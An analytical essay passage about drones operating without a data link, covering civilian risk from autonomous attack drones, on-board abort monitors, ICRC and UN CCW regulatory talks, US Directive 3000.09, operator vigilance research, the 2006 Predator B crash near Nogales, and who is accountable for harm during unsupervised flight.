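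Limiting how long a drone can fly after losing its link effectively reduces the risk that a civilian arrives before the strike. In the earlier calculation, cutting this time from 33 minutes to 20 seconds reduced the chance of a civilian arriving from 43% to 0.6%. Limiting the area helps if the attacker knows who is inside, for instance on a front line that civilians have left. But fewer areas are empty of civilians than maps indicate, because some residents stay and others come back for animals or belongings.

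Limiting the type of target reduces recognition errors. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with objects that become targets because of how they are used. A civilian bus might carry soldiers in the morning and have only civilian passengers by the time of the strike. In the earlier illustration, if the software looked for 5 tanks instead of 5 lorries and mistook only 0.1% of the 200 civilian vehicles for tanks, about 4% of the objects it picked out would be civilian instead of nearly half.

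None of these limits deals with people who surrender. A drone restricted to attacking tanks could still attack one whose crew has climbed out to surrender or lies wounded beside it. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because they might strike soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Attacking only objects reduces this risk, but people are often inside or beside them.

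### Whether the drone could abort by itself

A second reply is that on-board software, in the form of a runtime monitor, could cancel the attack in place of a person. It could do so if the drone lost sight of the marked object, left the permitted area or ran out of time, or if confidence in the identification fell. These checks are worth having, and all rely on things software can measure.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on things that are much harder to measure. The drone would have to recognise that a building had become a hospital, or estimate how many civilians were nearby and assess whether the harm to them would be excessive relative to the target's military value. Even if it could count people accurately, it would need a current estimate of that value, which may have changed since launch. A monitor can use a rough substitute, such as aborting whenever it detects anyone outside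 the target vehicle, but this would prevent many lawful attacks as well as some unlawful ones.

Military crews would then face the same pressure as the pipeline operator whose drone keeps diverting, with more at stake. A needless abort wastes a drone and may leave an enemy gun firing. The opponent may also learn what makes the drones turn away. A unit that loses several attacks to needless aborts has a strong reason to make the monitor less strict, and civilians near the target will not know about the change.

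A drone that aborts its attack also has to come down somewhere. The illustrative inspection drone can land in a meadow, but an attack drone that lands there leaves explosives where a farmer or a child could find them. If it destroys itself in the air, fragments fall on whatever is below. The *Rolling text* would have required states to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone without a link could therefore comply by using a timer to destroy or disable itself, although a timer cannot respond to the bus at the crossroads.

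### The comparison with missiles and artillery

Armies have long used weapons that they cannot call back after firing, including artillery shells and the many guided missiles that follow a target without further help. The law does not forbid these weapons merely for that reason. Supporters of autonomous drones can fairly ask why a drone that follows a marked tank for 20 seconds should face a stricter rule than a missile that does the same.

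When a person has identified and marked the target and the drone reaches it soon afterwards, the remaining risk resembles one that armies already accept. A drone may even compare well with artillery, because its operator watches the target until the link breaks and a small warhead aimed at one vehicle can do less damage than several shells that land around it.

The comparison weakens as the flight gets longer. A shell might be in the air for half a minute, while a drone flying at 30 m/s takes nearly 28 minutes to cover 50 km. Cruise missiles can already fly for longer than that, but they are expensive, and armies generally send them to fixed locations that analysts have studied. Cheap drones make it possible to carry out many more attacks with less study of each one.

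The comparison with artillery offers the least support for a drone that searches for a class of target. An artillery crew may miss, but a person chose where they aimed. Some older weapons also select their own targets, including sea mines and munitions that circle over an area until they detect a radar. Radars emit a distinctive signal and are usually military, but a drone that searches for lorries or people has no equally reliable sign by which to identify its targets.

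### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense set its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the 2023 edition's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can supervise and override.

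The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials chose the word "judgment" deliberately, arguing that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. Both the 2012 and 2023 editions of the directive use the phrase and require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

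According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the 2012 edition of the directive requires a weapon to end an attack or ask for further input if it cannot complete the attack as its operator intended. A drone without a link cannot ask, so it has to end the attack. The 2012 edition also has a rule for weapons it classes as semi-autonomous when they are carried on uncrewed vehicles. If communications fail, these weapons must not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

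Under those provisions, a drone that loses contact may finish its attack on a marked tank, but it may not start looking for another tank unless officials have approved the drone as an autonomous weapon. This distinction is useful because engineers can build and test it. However, it depends on what the operator intended. An operator who marked a lorry did not intend to hit a bus, but the drone will detect a conflict with that intention only if its instructions mention nearby vehicles.

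### What the Red Cross wants and what states have agreed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to stop the weapon, according to Playtech's *Armele care își aleg singure țintele avansează, dar regulile întârzie*.

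A drone designed to continue without a link could not meet that last condition while it has no link. But the Red Cross's proposals concern weapons that select their own targets. In the most common method in Ukraine, an operator marks one particular vehicle, so a person has selected the target. That method may therefore fall largely outside the proposed rules, even though nobody can stop the drone at the end of its flight.

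Governments have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the control measures in a draft from the summer of 2026 included a responsible chain of command, limits on each operation, and a guarantee that only a person could change the targets or the mission. People also had to be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

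The expert group adopted a weaker, non-binding text in early September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability matters most for a drone without a link, because there is no witness to question if investigators cannot reconstruct what the drone did.

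States also interpret the remaining words differently. Türkiye said for the record that control and human judgment do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The United States sought flexibility in how people exercise judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should decide its own forms and methods of control. At the same meeting, Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

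The review conference was held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the following morning. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions need consensus, so one objection can block them. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though its own forces depend on automation.

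The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Until at least 2028, a commander whose drone may lose its link has only the existing law of armed conflict and national policies to follow, with no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

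### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" through which commanders would take responsibility for actions they will not be able to supervise. Before the operation, while there is time to think, the people responsible for a weapon would set out what it may do in specified circumstances. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

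The directive would come only after commanders had worked with the weapon in development, simulations, exercises and trials, and knew how it behaved. Devitt suggests slowing down fast systems in simulation so that people can work through each decision, and speeding up slow ones so that long uneventful periods do not hide the important moments. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the directive had authorised.

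She developed the idea for weapons that act too fast or too slowly for people to supervise, and for large groups of them. It also suits a drone that loses its link. For an attack on a marked vehicle, a directive might record:

- who may mark a target, and what they must see before doing so
- the longest time the drone may fly after losing contact
- places where it must not attack even a valid target
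- what it does if it loses sight of the vehicle
- which commander answers for the result

As with the approval of the pipeline flight, this assigns responsibility to the person who had a real choice, not to the operator who happened to be holding the controls. Devitt uses a standard account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible only if they were free to decide, capable of deciding, and able to foresee the consequences reasonably well.

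The medical comparison has weaknesses, however. Patients give instructions about their own bodies, while a control directive authorises harm to people who have not consented to it. Patients can also change their directives for as long as they are able to decide, whereas a commander can change the instructions only until the link breaks. If something happens that the directive doesn't cover, a doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted, but the drone cannot work out what the commander would have wanted.

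Devitt also treats the directive as a kind of contract between people and the autonomous system. The *Rolling text* of the UN group rejects the idea that machines can carry legal duties and states that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. A directive is therefore better understood as an order for which the commander is accountable. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that nobody designed, and she leaves the specific legal requirements and operational limits to later work. She presents the idea as a philosophical proposal and reports no trial of it.

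A directive can also become a formality, like a long pre-flight checklist, if staff write it carefully for one operation and the commander then signs copies of it for the next 500.

### Oversight before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a broader framework in 2021. They define accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior officer. Their framework has three layers of control. The technical layer covers the weapon, the socio-technical layer covers the people who operate it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise them. Each layer needs controls before, during and after the weapon's use, which gives nine places to look for gaps.

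Applied to a one-way attack drone that loses its link, the framework might look like this:

| Layer | Before | During the silent flight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Tests, limits, checks of the software | On-board limits and abort rules | Whatever data the drone sent before contact ended |
| Socio-technical | Training, choice of target | Nothing | The crew's account and recordings |
| Governance | Legal review, rules for using force | Nothing | Investigation, if there is evidence |

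The framework shows how much oversight depends on the first column. An army may have excellent tests, training and legal reviews but still have nearly all its controls in that column. If the tests and the legal review share a false assumption, such as that civilians have left the area, nothing later in the process is likely to correct it.

However, the table can't show whether a control works, because an investigation that never finds fault would fill the same place in it as a thorough one. The layers also depend on one another, since a court cannot judge an explanation without evidence from the technical layer. Verdiesen, Dignum and Andrea Aler Tubella applied the framework to military surveillance drones in a second paper in 2021. They used only what people can observe before and after a flight, so a drone can be overseen without knowing how its software works. But a surveillance drone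 normally comes back, which gives people something to observe after the flight.

### Why review is weakest here

A successful one-way attack usually destroys the drone's stored pictures and flight log. The protected memory chip and hash chains described for civil drones help little if nobody can reach the wreck, which often lies in enemy-controlled territory.

The data the drone sent before the link broke survives at the operator's station. A recording of the video shows what the operator saw when they marked the target, so a reviewer can judge whether the choice was reasonable. The record stops when the link breaks and the software takes over. If the video ends with a military lorry in the centre of the picture, the reviewer can't tell whether the drone hit that lorry, a bus beside it or an empty road.

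The surviving logs also misrepresent the fleet, because drones that abort and come down on friendly ground can still deliver a full record, while those that complete their attacks cannot. Engineers may therefore learn a lot about needless aborts but very little about why drones hit the wrong target. If they use only those logs to improve the software, they will tend to make it abort less often.

When a drone loses its link before it strikes, armies try to learn the result from other sources. A second drone can film the strike from a distance. The same jammer may cut its link too, but it can send its pictures once it returns or leaves the jammed area. Its footage shows the explosion and perhaps who was nearby, but not what happened inside a building. Satellite images work for large objects in the open, though estimates of the damage can still differ widely. After Spider's Web, an attack on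 bombers parked on open concrete, Ukraine's security service said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and around 10 destroyed.

Ukraine also gives its drone units a reason to film their strikes. Under a government scheme, units earn points for hits they can confirm on video and exchange the points for equipment. This produces far more evidence than relying on crews' memories. But because the scheme rewards damage to the enemy, units have much less reason to submit videos that show mistakes. If nobody films a strike, there is no record of whether it was a hit or a mistake.

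Missing evidence raises the expected number of faulty flights, and the earlier formula can be used to estimate by how much. Suppose a second drone films one strike in five and a reviewer recognises a fault 70% of the time when there is film. It would then take about seven faulty strikes on average to recognise the fault. If the fault affects 2% of strikes and the unit carries out another 100 before a correction takes effect, two more faulty strikes would be expected, for a total of about nine. The equivalent total is about 1.5 for a pipeline operator who reads every log and acts within four flights. A faulty flight might mean a wasted trip up the valley for the pipeline company, but each faulty strike could be an attack on the wrong people.

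Investigators can also look for harm on the ground, through witnesses, hospital records and photographs that residents post online. The *Rolling text* would have required states to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations. During a war, though, the attacker can rarely visit the site, and the other side may hide its military losses or exaggerate the civilian ones. A lack of reported civilian deaths in a village the army cannot enter is almost no evidence that nobody died there.

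Testers have to collect the evidence before the drone is used in combat. On a test range, a crew can fly it with a dummy warhead, cut the link at different distances and recover the full log every time. The results can show how often the software keeps following the marked vehicle and how often it switches to another one. Testers can add dummies, extra vehicles and people who appear at the last moment on recorded video. But they will not have a log from the actual attack that shows which situations they missed.

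## How much live control adds, and what cannot replace it

How much live control adds depends on the operator. Operators get bored, divide their attention among several aircraft and sometimes cause emergencies themselves. A fair estimate of what is lost when a drone flies without a data link has to start from how well people supervise drones in practice.

### Attention over a long watch

Mackworth's laboratory studies of 1948 found that people become less likely to notice brief targets the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on this decline back to those studies. One explanation is that people get worse at telling targets from everything else. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Better instructions might help with the second problem, but the first probably calls for a break or a change of shift.

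*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports an experiment in which 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, they checked software that was supposed to mark enemy tanks among similar friendly ones. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other. With the less reliable software, the students' accuracy held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, possibly because they could see that the end was near. The other group's accuracy fell less and for a shorter time. Both groups agreed with the software less often as time went on, even though following the better software would have saved effort.

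The students were not trained pilots, but the delay before the decline is useful for judging how long an operator can stay attentive. The example pipeline flight lasts just over 13 minutes, so a fresh operator could probably watch all of it attentively. Lapses in attention are a stronger argument against relying on live control during long patrols.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran a four-hour simulation that asked for input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, the simulation required their input about 5% of the time, but they spent 11% of the time interacting with it. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and the runner-up did well by checking the simulation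 at regular intervals.

That strategy works if problems develop over minutes, but a drone at 15 m/s flies 450 m while its operator looks away for 30 seconds. Alan Hobbs also told Marchbank that operators can be startled when a monotonous flight suddenly becomes an emergency, so an operator who looks back at the right moment may still respond badly.

### One operator and several drones

Without a waiver, American rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time (*GURU*, 2026). Companies want to change this limit because it makes each flight expensive.

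*Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes tests for the FAA in which one remote operator handled up to six drones. The flight test, centred on an airport in New York State, had 17 scenarios and 87 flights, 47 with real drones and 40 with simulated ones. After each scenario, the crew rated their workload on a NASA scale from 0 to 100. The median was 23, compared with about 48 for piloting aircraft and 52 for air traffic control in a review of other studies. Only two people served as remote operators in the flight test, so the result gives little evidence of how much operators differ.

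A low workload also had a drawback, because a supervisor with little to do became complacent and reacted more slowly when something went wrong. Three traffic alerts at once were too many. The planners had allowed 9 seconds between an alert and the start of the avoiding manoeuvre. Ten responses, some of them automatic, averaged 3.9 seconds, but one took 24.7 seconds because the operator was already dealing with two other alerts. One of those came from a drone with an overly cautious alert setting. Ljungren considers three simultaneous alerts extremely unlikely at sites far from airports.

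The illustrative drone would fly 58 m in 3.9 seconds and 370 m in 24.7 seconds. A half-second satellite delay would add about 7 m, so the operator's reaction time matters more here than the delay. If the drone turned straight towards its geofence, an operator who took 3.9 seconds to react would need 101 m to stop it, including braking distance and a 5 m position error, but the widened corridor leaves only 60 m. An on-board monitor that reacts in one second would therefore protect that boundary better.

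People did catch two aircraft that the on-board equipment could not handle by itself. Ljungren calls them uncooperative, which usually means that an aircraft isn't broadcasting its position. Safety pilots standing on the airfield saw them approaching the New York airport and warned the remote operator. That warning would not have helped a drone with no link.

A group of drones is also harder to follow when its size suddenly changes. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. An operator who takes over a colleague's drones in an emergency would face a similar jump. Hunt and colleagues expect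 software to do most of the monitoring in practice, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

People may also overestimate how many drones they can manage. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could handle an average of 7.54 drones with advisory software and 6.83 without it, but these beliefs don't show how many they could actually handle. *GURU* cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots and their workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Even with only six drones, an operator who divides their time equally gives each one about 67 seconds of attention out of 400. That is more than a drone without a link receives, but far less than "live control" suggests.

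### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot accidentally shut off the fuel and then lost contact with the aircraft. The drone had a 20 m wingspan and could weigh up to 4.5 tonnes. US Customs and Border Protection was using it to patrol the border at night.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US accident investigation agency, describes a control room with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, where one lever controlled the fuel supply. On the second, the matching lever adjusted the camera and usually stood in the middle. If flight control was switched to the second console with the lever in that position, the fuel was shut off.

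During the flight, the first console froze. The pilot switched to the second without using the checklist or moving the lever forward as it required, and the engine stopped. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, a copy of the NTSB's database entry, reports that he said he was in a "hurry". He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console wasn't showing engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault.

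The pilot and a technician then cut the link on purpose. They expected the aircraft to begin its lost-link procedure, climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course while they looked for the problem. With its engine off, it could only descend, and it soon dropped out of radio contact. The pilot's former instructor arrived just after the shutdown and saw that the controls were in the wrong position, but by then nobody could reach the aircraft. It crashed within 100 yards (91 m) of a house, but no one was hurt.

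The aircraft also had two backups, a satellite link and an automatic ignition system. When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched off the satellite equipment to save battery power, which also disabled the ignition system because it depended on that equipment. The aircraft also switched off its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer follow it. According to SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), its lost-link route did not match the one the FAA had approved, and the pilot had not told the controllers about the change.

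Live control caused the engine failure but also offered the best chance of fixing it. The NTSB found that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem, as the crew of a similar Coast Guard drone had done in 2004. In the 2021 Global Hawk crash, by contrast, the pilot kept a link that should have been cut. In both cases, a crew with a frozen console made the wrong decision about whether to leave the aircraft to its automatic procedure.

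Preparation and review had also failed before the Predator took off. Its consoles had frozen nine times in three months, and staff had restarted them without finding the cause. The pilot had only 27 hours on this model, and his approval required an instructor in the control room. A drone flying without a link would have avoided the lever error, but it would still have been at risk because the organisation treated a recurring fault as normal.

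### What an operator adds in 10,000 flights

Suppose a drone meets 20 dangerous surprises in 10,000 flights. An on-board monitor catches 50% of them, and an operator independently catches 60%. The monitor alone would miss 10. The operator would catch six of those, leaving four that both miss. At 40 flights a month, 10,000 flights take nearly 21 years, so the operator would catch a danger that the monitor missed about once every three and a half years.

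These figures are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Missed by the monitor alone | Missed by both | Extra dangers the operator catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and monitor are independent | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Operator is inattentive half the time | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both rely on the same position estimate | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Nobody specified these kinds of surprise | 18 | 7.2 | 10.8 |

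In the second row, the operator catches 30% of the surprises. That figure may be too low, since some distracted people did well in the four-hour simulation.

In the third row, the operator still catches 12 of the 20, but the monitor also catches 10 of those. If the operator's map shows the same false position that the monitor uses, having the operator watch it adds little. Live video would make the operator more independent of the monitor.

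The last row assumes that the monitor catches only 10% of the surprises while the operator still catches 60%. People also struggle with unfamiliar dangers, but even an operator who caught 40% would add 7.2. A second monitor in place of the operator would help much less here, because engineers would also have to specify what it looks for.

The table leaves out dangers that the operator creates. If an operator's serious mistakes caused 12 more dangers in 10,000 flights, or one in about 830, and the monitor caught half of them, the remaining six would cancel the whole benefit in the first row. Simple controls and good training therefore affect the value of live supervision as much as attention does. A company that wants to fly without a link needs to know what kinds of surprise its route produces, as well as how reliable its monitor is.

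### What preparation and review cannot fully replace

#### Recognising a situation no rule foresaw

A person can see that something matters without having a rule for it. The rescue crew in Colorado redirected their drone to a second lightning strike that nobody knew about at take-off, and the instructor at Nogales saw what was wrong just by looking at the controls.

A drone can handle some new situations without understanding them, by detecting that something is unusual and stopping. This works for dangers that change something the drone measures, as long as it has somewhere safe to land. It fails when the sensors record nothing unusual, as with the injured walker, or when stopping is the wrong response.

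#### Stopping harm that nobody can undo

Review after a flight can't protect the first person a drone hurts. Supporters of flying without a link can answer that an operator should keep people and crewed aircraft away from the drone, and that a person watching a screen would often react too late to help.

This argument is convincing for dangers that develop in seconds, because the reaction times from the FAA tests suggest that an on-board monitor would usually act sooner than an operator. It is less convincing for dangers that take minutes to develop. If a helicopter base calls to say that a rescue flight will enter the valley in three minutes, an operator with a link has time to land the drone, but a drone without a link would keep flying.

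The reply mostly succeeds if the operator can reserve the airspace and close the ground beneath the route. It succeeds only partly over an open valley, where a stop command would supply much of what is missing.

#### Noticing a change after release

The information used to approve a flight starts to go out of date as soon as the drone takes off, but it can be updated during the flight. If the drone in the example climbs above the ridge to exchange messages, the operator can pass on what a ground camera or a worker has seen. The drone can also examine a landing site before it descends.

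These measures deal well with slow changes, such as a trailer parked on the landing site. However, the message exchange works by restoring part of the link, so it supports using partial links rather than no link at all. A drone that can receive nothing depends on its own sensors, which may be pointing the wrong way.

#### Answering an adversary who adapts

An attacker who watches several flights can learn where the drone turns, what makes it land and which signals it relies on. The calculation for 10,000 flights no longer applies, because the attacker chooses what surprise the drone meets. Suppose a trick works on every flight, a reviewer recognises it 70% of the time, and the correction takes four more flights to arrive. The earlier formula gives 1 ÷ 0.7 + 4, or about 5.4 successful attacks on average before the flights stop. A live operator might respond during the first attack.

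But attackers often target the link first, so live control may fail just when the operator needs it. A drone that accepts no commands during the flight also can't obey forged ones. *GURU* cites a DARPA programme, CODE, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. An operator can also vary the route and time of day so that an observer learns less from each flight.

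This reply shows that a link doesn't always help against an attacker, but not that a drone can handle a new trick by itself. Engineers can prepare an aircraft for the loss of communications and GPS, but they cannot test it against an attack nobody has thought of. Against a capable opponent, neither a live operator nor a good flight plan is dependable, and the safest choice may be not to fly.

### Who answers for harm during the silence

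Suppose the illustrative drone diverts at km 5 and injures a walker as it lands. Nobody was controlling it, but several people had made choices that led to the injury:

| Who | When they would have most to answer for |
|---|---|
| Planner | They chose a landing site beside a marked footpath |
| Approver | They released the drone although nobody had checked the site for months |
| Manufacturer | The software landed outside the site the plan specified |
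| Reviewer | An earlier log showed the same fault, and they passed the flight |
| Company | Its contract left no time for checks or repairs |

A crash can have several causes at once. In the Nogales crash, the NTSB gave the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. It listed the recurring console failures, the manufacturer's maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight of the programme as contributing factors. Although a pilot was at the controls, the investigators also examined the equipment, maintenance and oversight, and they could do the same for a flight without a pilot.

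Everyone involved may blame someone else. The planner can say the approver signed the plan, the approver can say the reviewer passed the drone, and the reviewer can say the manufacturer never explained the warning. The company can reduce this risk by naming, before the flight, one person responsible for each decision. It should also compensate the walker first and settle with the manufacturer afterwards, because an injured person shouldn't have to work out which part of the process failed.

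#### Whether a good log settles blame

A log can show that the drone followed its plan, but not that the plan was reasonable. If the walker was on the landing site because the planner had ignored a footpath, a perfect log of the drone landing as planned would be evidence against the planner.

In the Nogales investigation, recorded data confirmed the lever's position, but the investigators learned about the training and the ignored faults from interviews, training files and maintenance records. Nobody had recorded the telephone calls between the pilot, air traffic controllers and support staff, so the NTSB couldn't judge how well they had communicated. A company that flies drones without a data link should therefore record what the approver knew, which objections people raised and why the approver rejected them.

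Even a thorough investigation doesn't determine who has to pay. US law bars parties from using the NTSB's finding of probable cause as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still prove that it was not. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to preserve logs, including those that show their software failing.

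### Whether approval before the flight is enough

*GURU* supports moving people from continuous piloting to setting the mission's aims and limits, authorising actions and handling exceptions, while the aircraft deals with anything that needs a fast response. An approver has time to think, colleagues to consult and the power to refuse, whereas the pilot at Nogales had a frozen screen in the middle of the night and little experience of the aircraft. It may be fairer to hold somebody responsible for a considered decision than for a hurried one.

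*GURU*'s division of work still includes exceptions, though, and a person can handle those during a flight only with a link. Cameron Devries, a programme manager at the drone maker Textron Systems Australia, told Marchbank that a human will need to make the final decision until people sufficiently trust how an AI system makes decisions. On that view, approval before take-off isn't enough if the software will later make choices that the approver cannot predict.

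European regulators took a position between these in 2019. SKYbrary quotes EASA as expecting autonomous operations to need an authorisation, and not to qualify for its standard scenarios, until there was enough experience with them. This position allows approval in advance, but only after someone has examined the particular operation.

After the Nogales accident, the NTSB also recommended strengthening both live control and automatic procedures, because a pilot had caused the accident and an automatic procedure had failed to prevent it. It asked the border agency to have a backup pilot or an equivalent safeguard available during flights. It also asked for a way to restart the engine during a lost-link procedure without the ordinary radio link, for example by having the aircraft do it automatically.

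Part of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility and protection as the same thing. Someone who approves a flight beforehand can be responsible for it if they understood the hazards, set limits the drone could follow and were free to refuse. But their approval doesn't give the walker at km 5 anyone who can stop the drone. They have also accepted a risk on behalf of the walker, who never agreed to it.

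Approving a flight without a data link is easiest to defend when the likely loss is the drone itself. When the flight puts strangers at risk, the company should have to show that the drone's on-board protections do at least as well as an operator realistically would on that route. The approval should expire when the software, the season or the use of the land changes, because the approver assessed the flight under different conditions.
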